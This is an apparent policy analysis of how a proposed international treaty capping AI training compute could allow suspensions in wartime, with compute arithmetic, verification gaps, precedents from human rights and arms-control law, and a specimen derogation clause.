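A limit in FLOP is more precise than many protected rights. Judges have to decide case by case whether treatment is inhuman, but an engineer can calculate whether a run will exceed 10^24 operations. Miotti's earlier draft treaty, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), sets that limit for "civilian or military" systems. It also bans human-level AI, which it defines less precisely as matching human performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", so governments could argue for years about whether a model met the definition.

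Even a numerical threshold needs careful wording. Miotti's text counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now train mostly with shorter numbers that chips process faster, so a literal reading might exclude most of a modern training run. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting all operations both as 16-bit equivalents and in whatever format the developer used, then taking the higher total.

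What the number cannot do is keep track of the danger. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy today as it did in 1974, but a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model each year as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a treaty must lower its limit at the same rate to forbid the same ability:

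limit after *t* years = 10^24 ÷ 3^*t*

After a little over four years, the limit would have to be 10^22 FLOP, the size below which the MIRI draft requires no permission. Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine has already lasted longer than that. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Their draft restricts research into better methods to slow such progress, but a government at war might hide this research in a military laboratory.

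Post-training, the further training of a finished model, creates another gap because a government could improve a powerful pre-treaty model with far less computation than it took to build. The MIRI draft's stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for such runs narrows this gap, but its definitions don't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. A developer could argue that twenty runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP were all lawful and needed no permission, although they add up to nearly twice the limit.

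The training limit doesn't cover inference, the use of a finished model. Some models give better answers if they compute for longer, so a government could get more out of an old model by giving it more chips. It could also improve the instructions that users give the model, since the draft expressly excludes this from its definition of training methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the size of a training run only "sometimes a proxy" for risk and say that agreements may also have to cover inference and post-training.

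The most worrying use of inference would be research into better AI. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence in this way. That judgement may already be out of date. By June 2026, Amodei had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were producing most of the code at major AI companies. A state could obey a ban on large training runs throughout a war and still use its existing models to discover how to train a dangerous one with fewer operations.

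A FLOP limit is still useful despite these gaps, because large runs remain an important way to build more capable models and banning them would delay those models. But a government's promise never to exceed 10^24 FLOP would offer less protection each year unless the treaty allowed the number to change.

### Is a core that can change in wartime still a core?

Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the training limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China can each veto that approval, so in a war between them, either could keep an outdated limit in force by blocking a reduction.

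The Council can also amend any article of the agreement by consensus, without the consent of the other parties. If the United States and China were fighting a common enemy, they could lawfully raise the limit for everyone, including themselves. Miotti's 2023 draft has a different weakness. It requires a yearly review of the main limit and lets a future international agency lift that limit if the agency finds compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Whoever controlled the agency in wartime would have a strong motive to find that evidence.

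Human rights law suggests that a list of protected rights can change without losing its purpose. European states have lengthened theirs through protocols, which banned the death penalty first in peacetime and later in war as well. But a power to shorten the list during an emergency would defeat its purpose, because removing a right would amount to a derogation. By the same reasoning, a treaty could let its technical body lower the training limit during a war but forbid anyone to raise it until the war was over.

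A government might also fairly object that a technical body could lower the limit without a belligerent's consent, perhaps in the middle of a training run that was lawful when it began. European states, by contrast, choose whether to accept each new protocol. If officials from hostile countries had influence over the body's decision, they could use it to handicap that government's army. Lowering the limit on a fixed schedule agreed in peacetime, for example to a third of the previous level every year, would remove most of that influence. But a schedule would be cruder, since progress might be faster or slower than it assumed.

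### What if the enemy trains anyway?

A state that refuses to torture prisoners does not become much weaker when its enemy tortures them. The torture ban protects each prisoner, whose right to that protection does not depend on how his government behaves. A ban on dangerous training runs also protects people, but it does so by restraining every government at once. If only one state complies, it may lose the war and still be exposed to the dangers the ban was meant to prevent.

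The general law of treaties makes a similar distinction. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may suspend a multilateral treaty if another party's serious breach "radically changes the position of every party". Disarmament treaties are the standard example. But the same article forbids parties to respond to a breach by suspending those rules in treaties "of a humanitarian character" that protect people, such as the ban on reprisals against prisoners of war.

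A training ban looks much more like a disarmament rule than a humanitarian one. Its supporters could argue that a rule to prevent human extinction protects people more than any other, but the humanitarian exception in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties was written for treaties like the Geneva Conventions, and a court might not extend it to a limit on computing. Negotiators could settle the question themselves, because Article 60 also lets a treaty set its own rule for breaches. The treaty could state that one party's forbidden run does not release the others from the ban.

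Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and said he saw no way to persuade them otherwise without a means of enforcement. The LessWrong post *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* quotes this passage and suggests that he is as fatalistic about slowing AI down as the people he criticises are about its dangers. He may be too pessimistic about enforcement, but a government that had just discovered an enemy's forbidden training run would probably share his view.

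The reply is that a second dangerous run doesn't cancel the first. If each run had a 10 per cent chance of producing an AI that nobody could control, and the chances were independent, two runs would raise the total risk to 19 per cent:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

The chances might not be independent, since both countries would probably use similar methods and make similar mistakes. The second run could then add less than nine points, but it would still protect nobody if the first model went wrong. It would help only if the first model stayed under its maker's control and the second let the other side defend against it. Scher and colleagues doubt that this defence would work in time, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper to carry out than to stop.

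The League of Nations' draft of 1930 made a similar distinction. Its ban on poison gas depended on reciprocity, but its ban on germ warfare did not. The draft gives no reason, but an obvious one is that a disease can spread back to the army that released it. The ban on a dangerous training run should survive an enemy's breach if the run could likewise harm the country that conducts it, but if the harm would fall mainly on the enemy, as with gas, a government would want to be free to respond in kind.

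The threat of a response can also prevent the first breach. Many states joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 but reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, and fear of retaliation is one common explanation of why armies in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. An unconditional training ban would give up this deterrent. If the treaty forbids states to answer a banned run with one of their own, it has to give them another way to stop such runs.

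### Permission to use force

The MIRI draft relies on the "Protective Actions" of Article XII, which let a party sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware on credible evidence that someone is using it or is about to use it to develop superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the party should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets the article's requirements, and the Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards.

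Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider such attacks whether or not a treaty mentioned them. They also think that writing the threat down makes it more likely to deter a government that wrongly expects to benefit from superintelligence, and that the conditions make the power harder to abuse. Both points are reasonable. If a government knows that a rival will destroy its data centre, it has less reason to start a forbidden run, and the rival, knowing it can destroy the data centre, has less reason to start its own.

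But the article could also start or widen a war. Under the draft's definitions, any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP to improve drone guidance could therefore satisfy the first condition for an air strike, although the strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate. Each party judges the evidence for itself. The Executive Council can condemn an attack only by consensus, so it could not condemn the United States or China without that country's agreement.

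The timetable makes mistakes more likely. Under the draft's dispute procedure, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A large cluster could complete a forbidden run well before the explanation is due. A party that feared such a run might decide it could not wait, and the article's emergency exception would let it skip sanctions as well.

Suppose two countries are at war and one of them closes ten data centres to inspectors. At one site, its army is using a permitted model to analyse satellite images. A neutral treaty member detects the heavy power use and wrongly concludes that a forbidden training run has begun. If it bombs the site, it enters the war on the other side, whatever the treaty says about retaliation. A country that joined the treaty for protection against AI would then have lost part of its defences to another member.

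The legal basis is doubtful too. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Governments disagree about whether a state may strike first even when an attack is imminent, and a training run is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, and a state that never joined the agreement has not consented to being bombed.

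Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after those strikes. Trained models are much easier to move than uranium, so an attack on a data centre might destroy the evidence and miss the model.

The draft's commentary also mentions a possible switch inside each chip cluster that would let American or Chinese officials permanently disable the other country's chips. Using the switch would kill nobody directly, but in a war between the two countries, each side could shut down the other's military AI, including permitted models. Few governments would keep such a switch working once the fighting started.

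### Would anyone notice?

The ban and the right to use force are both of little use if nobody can tell that a run has taken place. Human rights treaties prohibit torture even though torturers hide it, because a state's duty to its prisoners does not depend on what other states can see. But the parties to a training ban restrain themselves partly because they expect others to do the same, so secret breaches would weaken their reason for keeping the ban.

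The number of chips strongly affects how visible a breach would be. The times in the table are for H100s running at full speed. Real runs would take longer, perhaps more than twice as long. Except in the last row, the last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of sites that nobody has tried to hide.

| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | What an outsider could see |
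|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Unusually large cooling plant and about 10 megawatts of power use |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | A very large site, difficult but not impossible to hide |

A state could exceed the MIRI limit with a container of chips that looks like thousands of other containers. Large sites are much easier to detect by satellite. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government actively concealed them.

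Sales records help narrow the search. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A government would need only a fraction of those for a forbidden run, if it could gather them in one place or connect several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that improvements in distributed training may make it possible to train one large model across sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

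People may be easier to find than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. If fifty of them stopped publishing and moved to the same military base, foreign intelligence would probably notice. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But in wartime, an engineer who reported a secret military project to an international body might face a treason charge, and might not want to help the enemy anyway.

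A higher limit would be easier to enforce. To reach 10^27 FLOP within a year, a state would need more than 30,000 H100s running continuously at full speed, and probably twice as many in practice. It might be able to hide the chips, but it would also have to hide their power supply, cooling and staff for months. A treaty could therefore keep 10^24 FLOP as its ordinary limit and protect only a higher one, near 10^27, from suspension in war. Armies could then ask for relief from the lower limit while the higher one stayed in force, and the runs still forbidden would be those most likely to endanger the state that conducted them.

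A protected limit of 10^27 FLOP would leave a smaller margin for error. At the current pace of progress, a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over six years would match a run of 10^27 FLOP today, so the protected limit would also have to fall during a long war. If dangerous abilities turned out to appear at 10^26 FLOP, the protected ban would permit runs it was meant to prevent.

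## Which AI duties could lapse in war, and how would the clause read?

Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, a government at war could safely postpone model evaluations and stop asking foreign inspectors to approve its smaller training runs. It could not safely suspend every check on its chips, even briefly, because unchecked chips could quickly complete a forbidden run. Suspending every check would be safe only if the treaty protected a much higher training limit than the draft's 10^24 FLOP.

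### How long can the checks stop?

Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days. Rounding this to a week gives 16 × 7 = 112 chip-days, where a chip-day is one H100 working for one day. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger and takes 11,200 chip-days, while a run of 10^27 FLOP takes 11.2 million. The number of unchecked chips that could finish a forbidden run before the checks resumed is then:

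chips needed = chip-days for the run ÷ days without checks

| Time without checks | Chips needed for 10^24 FLOP | Chips needed for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11,200 | 11.2 million |
| 1 week | 1,600 | 1.6 million |
| 30 days | 373 | 373,000 |
| 90 days | 124 | 124,000 |
| 1 year | 31 | 31,000 |

The figures assume the chips process 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. They also assume fast connections between the chips and a government that has prepared its code and data in advance. Less efficient training would take longer, while newer chips that can train on 4-bit numbers might halve the time. The table applies only to chips that nobody is monitoring, even remotely. If remote monitors still show what a cluster is doing, a late report does little harm.

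At the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, almost any gap in monitoring is long enough for a forbidden training run. Parties update their chip registers every 90 days, and about 125 chips could finish such a run between two updates. That interval is acceptable in peacetime only because inspectors and monitors watch the chips between updates. The draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models is even harder to protect, since 160 chips could reach it in a week.

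A limit of 10^27 FLOP allows more time. The largest hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten considered, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, would take 112 days to reach it. If the checks stopped for thirty days, the site could complete about a quarter of the run. But a leading AI power could not close all its declared data centres for that long, and two million unchecked chips, if a government could link them, would reach the limit in less than six days.

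Short gaps also add up. Developers save copies of a model and can resume from the latest one, so a government that closed a site to inspection for ten days every month could spread a forbidden training run over a year. A treaty should therefore limit the total number of unchecked chip-days as well as the length of each gap. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar method for peacetime, called compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips do, lets a verifier test samples of the record, and then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

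Slower cables could allow longer gaps between inspections. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to its users but not the much larger flow of data between chips during training. A single group would need 88 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 240 years to reach 10^27. If the restriction held, inspectors could stay away for a month even under the draft's own limit. But soldiers with access to the building could replace the cables, and better methods of training across distant chips would make slow connections less of an obstacle.

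### Sorting the duties

The table sorts the draft's main duties by what a government at war might reasonably ask to suspend and what the other parties would still need to know. It assumes two training limits, the ordinary one of 10^24 FLOP and a higher, protected one near 10^27 FLOP.

| Duty | In war | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on runs above the protected limit | Never suspended | A breach could endanger countries outside the war |
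| Whistleblower protection | Never suspended | Engineers may be the only witnesses after inspectors leave |
| Remote chip monitoring | Reduced | It can continue where visits are too dangerous |
| On-site inspectors | Reduced | Neutral inspectors can replace those from enemy states |
| Chip registers | Reduced | Other parties need the totals, but addresses would help an enemy choose targets |
| Non-interference with intelligence satellites | Reduced | Armies will jam enemy satellites but can spare neutral ones |
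| Ban on runs between the two limits | Suspendable for a single run | An army may need a specialised model |
| Prior approval of runs below 10^24 FLOP | Suspendable | An enemy inspector could refuse every request |
| Challenge inspections | Suspendable | An enemy could use them to search military sites |
| Model evaluations | Suspendable | Officials can test saved copies later |

Whistleblower protection, like the training ban, should stay in force during war because it can expose violations of the ban when other checks have stopped. The American Convention preserves habeas corpus in emergencies for much the same reason. The draft covers only reports of treaty violations and other activities that seriously threaten human survival, so it would not give an engineer the right to reveal where an army keeps its drones.

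But the draft would need an important change so that, in wartime, only officials from states outside the conflict receive engineers' reports of secret training runs. The draft requires its technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If an American engineer reported a secret training run during a war with China, the report would go to Beijing, and few engineers would accept that.

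The ban on research into more efficient training is a harder case. If wartime researchers found a way to train dangerous models with less compute, the method would still be known after the war, which is a good reason never to suspend the ban. But a few researchers with ordinary computers could break the ban unnoticed, so including it in the non-derogable core would mostly be a statement of principle.

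Remote monitoring can be limited to checking whether a cluster might be training a large model. Measurements of power use and network traffic, sent after a delay, would reveal less about military work than a list of every program. They would also be less reliable, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could expose a state determined to cheat. Better monitoring devices could be built into the chips, but Scher and colleagues expect it would take two to five years to develop ones that could withstand tampering by a capable government. A government at war would also need the right to disconnect any switch that let an enemy disable its chips remotely.

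Until such devices exist, the treaty depends on people visiting data centres. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any large cluster within 12 hours. Ukraine has had no such airport since Russia's invasion in 2022. A wartime rule could instead require a monthly visit by neutral inspectors, who could travel by train.

Each party could deposit a sealed register of its chips with a neutral custodian. The other parties would receive only the total number of chips and a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the register that would no longer match if anyone altered the register. After the war, the custodian could open the register and confirm that it was unchanged. As a precedent for confidential registers, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their nuclear sites in a classified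 agreement under the START I treaty of 1991.

The draft's rule on satellites needs narrowing because it also covers cyber and signals intelligence, and forbids parties to hide their activities from such surveillance. No army would leave its networks open to enemy spies or give up camouflage. An army could more easily promise not to blind neutral satellites or conceal the cooling and power equipment of declared data centres.

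Of the duties in the last group, challenge inspections would be the most harmful to suspend, because they are the main way to check a suspected secret site. But the draft lets foreign officials search people and vehicles leaving the site while inspectors wait for access, which in wartime could mean enemy officers searching army lorries. A reasonable compromise is to postpone the inspection and require the host to preserve the site.

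Evaluations can also wait if the owner keeps an unaltered copy of each model. Scher and Thiergart point out that officials must be able to confirm they are testing the same model the owner trained or used. Without a fingerprint recorded at the time, a government could later present a harmless substitute.

### Military data centres

Scher and colleagues recognise that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all. Their draft allows lighter checks at military and intelligence sites but still requires evidence that nobody there is training dangerous models. This concession creates a loophole in war, because a government can call any building military and, after an invasion, might have good reason to take over commercial data centres.

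One solution is to give each party an allowance of unchecked chip-days and let its army decide where to use them. An allowance of a quarter of the chip-days needed for a run of 10^27 FLOP would be 2.8 million. An army could keep 10,000 chips secret for 280 days, or 93,000 for thirty. Once the allowance ran out, it would have to admit neutral inspectors or switch the chips off. Labelling more buildings as military would not help, because their chips would count against the same allowance.

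If the treaty protected the draft's own limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same rule would allow only 2,800 chip-days. An army with 10,000 secret chips would use these up in less than seven hours. Negotiators who want to protect that limit therefore can't offer armies a meaningful exemption from monitoring unless the armies' secret clusters are very small.

A serious drawback of the higher limit is that the other parties could no longer be confident of detecting runs between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, which would remain illegal without special permission. Scher and colleagues would probably reject that limit because it gives up their wide safety margin.

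### Two rules that already waive AI checks

Two existing rules, one European and one American, let officials skip AI checks under pressure. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment to show that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. High-risk systems include some for policing, border control and essential infrastructure. Under Article 46, a national authority may temporarily allow a particular system into use while its assessment is still under way, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In an urgent case, police or civil protection agencies may use the system first and request permission during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all its output.

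Article 46 relaxes the procedure but keeps the standard. The authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. It must also inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object, and the Commission can have the permission withdrawn. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI remain in force. The article is too new to have much of a track record. It also wouldn't help an army, because the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

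Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023), but not the legal review, which checks whether the weapon complies with the law.

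There is no public record of anyone using the waiver. A department spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense noted that this could mean that no weapon had met the criteria or that officials had granted waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. Section 1061 of a U.S. Congress defence bill, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would partly close it by requiring the department to notify congressional committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons and expected duration.

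The directive may also have changed since 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that another bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. Pressure to use a waiver could grow. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

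Neither rule covers training runs, but Article 46 is the better model for a treaty because outsiders learn of each waiver and can overrule it. Under the directive, the department that wants the weapon also grants the waiver. Article 46 also discourages officials from misusing the urgent procedure, since they lose the results if the authority later refuses permission. The treaty equivalent would be deleting any model produced by an unlawful run, although inspectors would struggle to prove that no copy survived.

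### A specimen clause

The following clause is the author's illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. Its conditions come mainly from the human rights treaties, and its figures come from the chip arithmetic above. The unit is the H100 chip-day, as in that arithmetic, and other chips would count according to their speed.

1. *Trigger.* A Party may suspend duties under this Article during an armed conflict that threatens the life of the nation.
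2. *Necessity.* It may suspend a duty only at sites where the conflict strictly requires this, and only if neutral inspectors could not do the work safely.
3. *Notice.* Within 48 hours, the Party shall tell all other Parties which duties it has suspended, why, and for how many chips. It need not reveal where the chips are. A suspension without notice has no effect.
4. *Expiry.* A suspension ends after 30 days unless the Party renews it with fresh reasons. The Party's unchecked chips may not accumulate more than a quarter of the H100 chip-days needed for a run at the Protected Limit.
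5. *Protected list.* No Party may suspend the ban on training runs above the Protected Limit, the protection of whistleblowers, or this Article. The Protected Limit is 10^27 FLOP and falls to a third of its previous level each year. No one may raise it during the conflict.
6. *Essential checks.* Remote monitors or restricted network connections shall remain in place at every declared site, and neutral inspectors shall confirm this every 30 days. Chips without these checks count as unchecked. When the allowance in paragraph 4 runs out, the Party shall restore the checks or switch the chips off.
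7. *Review.* A panel of five experts from neutral states may end a suspension by majority vote. It may also permit a particular training run above the ordinary limits but below the Protected Limit.
8. *Restoration.* Within 30 days of the end of a suspension, the Party shall reopen its sites and hand over its sealed registers, its records of chip use and a copy of every model it trained above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors may rerun samples of the recorded work.
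9. *Other articles.* A suspension is not in itself evidence of a forbidden run. A Party that gives notice of withdrawal loses its rights under this Article.

The allowance is only a quarter of a forbidden run because the arithmetic may be wrong and a government may also have hidden chips. It shrinks with the Protected Limit, and in the second year it would fall from 2.8 million to about 930,000 chip-days. A long war would therefore require tighter monitoring each year. Governments would resent this, but otherwise the risk would grow as training becomes more efficient.

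The first sentence of paragraph 9 is there because the MIRI draft provides for military strikes on suspected AI projects. Without that sentence, another party might treat a lawfully closed data centre as grounds for an attack. The sentence doesn't prevent a strike if separate evidence points to a forbidden run.

### A war between the two leading powers

Suppose the United States and China go to war over Taiwan, and each sends the other's inspectors home on the first day. Under the current draft, supervised training would stop in both countries, because inspectors from both must be present to approve each run. Under the specimen clause, each government could notify the other parties and continue its smaller runs, but it would still be bound by the higher limit.

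If the United States closed sites with 500,000 chips and disconnected the monitors, it would use up the allowance of 2.8 million chip-days in less than six days. It would then have to switch the chips off or admit neutral inspectors, who might be hard to find. Beijing would probably distrust inspectors from Japan or the Netherlands, and Washington would distrust those from China's close partners. The treaty body would have to recruit and train enough inspectors from countries both sides accept before any war began.

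The fighting could also destroy evidence. If a missile hit a Chinese data centre, the United States could not easily tell how many chips had burned and how many had been moved beforehand. Records of what the chips had computed might also be lost. Paragraph 8 would then be of little use. Inspectors returning to Iran's bombed nuclear sites face a similar problem, and may never account for all the uranium.

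New chips would create another gap. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it does for its nuclear sites. Their draft requires AI chip production to stop wherever monitoring is impossible, so Taiwan's factories would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors fled the island. Whichever side controlled the factories would have a strong reason to ignore that rule.

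In this war, the clause might last for weeks but probably not for years. It would let each government expel enemy inspectors without appearing to abandon the ban, which could prevent a panicked race in the first days. Once the allowance ran out, compliance would depend on whether each government still believed the other was complying.

### A war with a third state

Suppose a smaller party with 60,000 H100-equivalents is invaded by a neighbour outside the treaty. Missiles threaten two data centres with 20,000 chips between them, and the government closes both to inspectors and disconnects their monitors. The panel can readily accept that the life of the nation is at stake. The allowance would last 140 days, and the government could use the draft's emergency procedure to move the chips to a safer region in the meantime.

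Even if every check in the country failed, its 60,000 chips would take about six months to reach 10^27 FLOP, which would give other parties time to notice the missing reports, send neutral inspectors and offer help. The same chips would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than five hours. The clause therefore works much better for a small country than for a leading AI power, provided that the protected limit is high.

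A distant war, by contrast, would probably not meet the clause's first condition. If the United States bombed a regional power on another continent, American data centres would be in little danger, and inspectors could continue working there. The government might still want to keep a military model secret, but it would have to rely on the draft's permanent arrangements for sensitive sites.

The hardest case is a war in which one leading power fights a smaller party that the other leading power arms. The supplier is formally outside the conflict, but few people would consider its inspectors neutral. The treaty's definition of neutrality should exclude states that arm a belligerent or share intelligence with it, even though this would leave fewer inspectors available.

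### Who could rule on the emergency?

The draft's own institutions could not perform this task, because the United States and China can each veto their decisions. If either falsely claimed an emergency, it could block any finding against itself, even in a war with a third state. Adding members to the Executive Council would not help as long as the Council needed consensus.

Paragraph 4 would help somewhat by making a suspension expire unless the government renews it, so deadlock in the Council could not prolong it indefinitely. But a government that judges its own emergency can renew the suspension every month, as El Salvador's legislature has done. If each renewal required the Council's approval instead, an enemy with a veto could refuse a genuine request.

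The specimen clause therefore gives the decision to a panel that excludes both sides. The League of Nations' 1930 voting rule was a weaker version of this. The parties would need to agree on a pool of experts in peacetime and choose five by lot when a war began. They would also have to exempt the panel's decisions from the vetoes, since the draft would otherwise let either power overrule the panel.

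The two leading powers may refuse. They accept the agreement partly because it gives them vetoes, and neither would want to explain its war plans to a panel of five foreigners. They might accept a panel that can only publish an opinion. Such a panel could not reopen a data centre, but its opinion would influence other governments that were considering sanctions or an attack under the treaty. An unfavourable opinion would also make it harder for a belligerent to claim that secrecy was necessary.

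The panel would also have to act much faster than the judges in Strasbourg. It should be able to order the checks restored while it examines the evidence.

### Would withdrawal defeat the clause?

A government that disliked the panel's decision could announce that it was withdrawing from the treaty. Even if the war itself did not meet the draft's test for withdrawal, the government could argue that foreign experts had endangered it by ordering it to open its data centres during an invasion. That order would certainly be related to AI, as the test requires.

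The draft's harsh terms for leaving favour the clause, because few governments would leave on those terms if they could instead keep their chips and exclude inspectors from the most sensitive sites for a few months. Leaving would be much more tempting if the notice period were shorter and governments didn't have to give up their chips.

Combining suspension with withdrawal would be more dangerous than using either alone. A government could suspend inspections, train a forbidden model during the gap, and then announce its withdrawal before inspectors returned. Paragraph 9 is meant to prevent this by ending the suspension as soon as the government gives notice of withdrawal. The government would then owe inspectors full access for the whole notice year, along with the records of what its chips had done.

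Delaying withdrawal until the war ends, as the Mine Ban Treaty does, could not stop a government that was prepared to ignore its duties, even if it made the treaty look stronger. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted years of sanctions for the sake of its nuclear weapons. A government that believed a forbidden model would save it from defeat might make the same choice, whatever notice period the treaty required.
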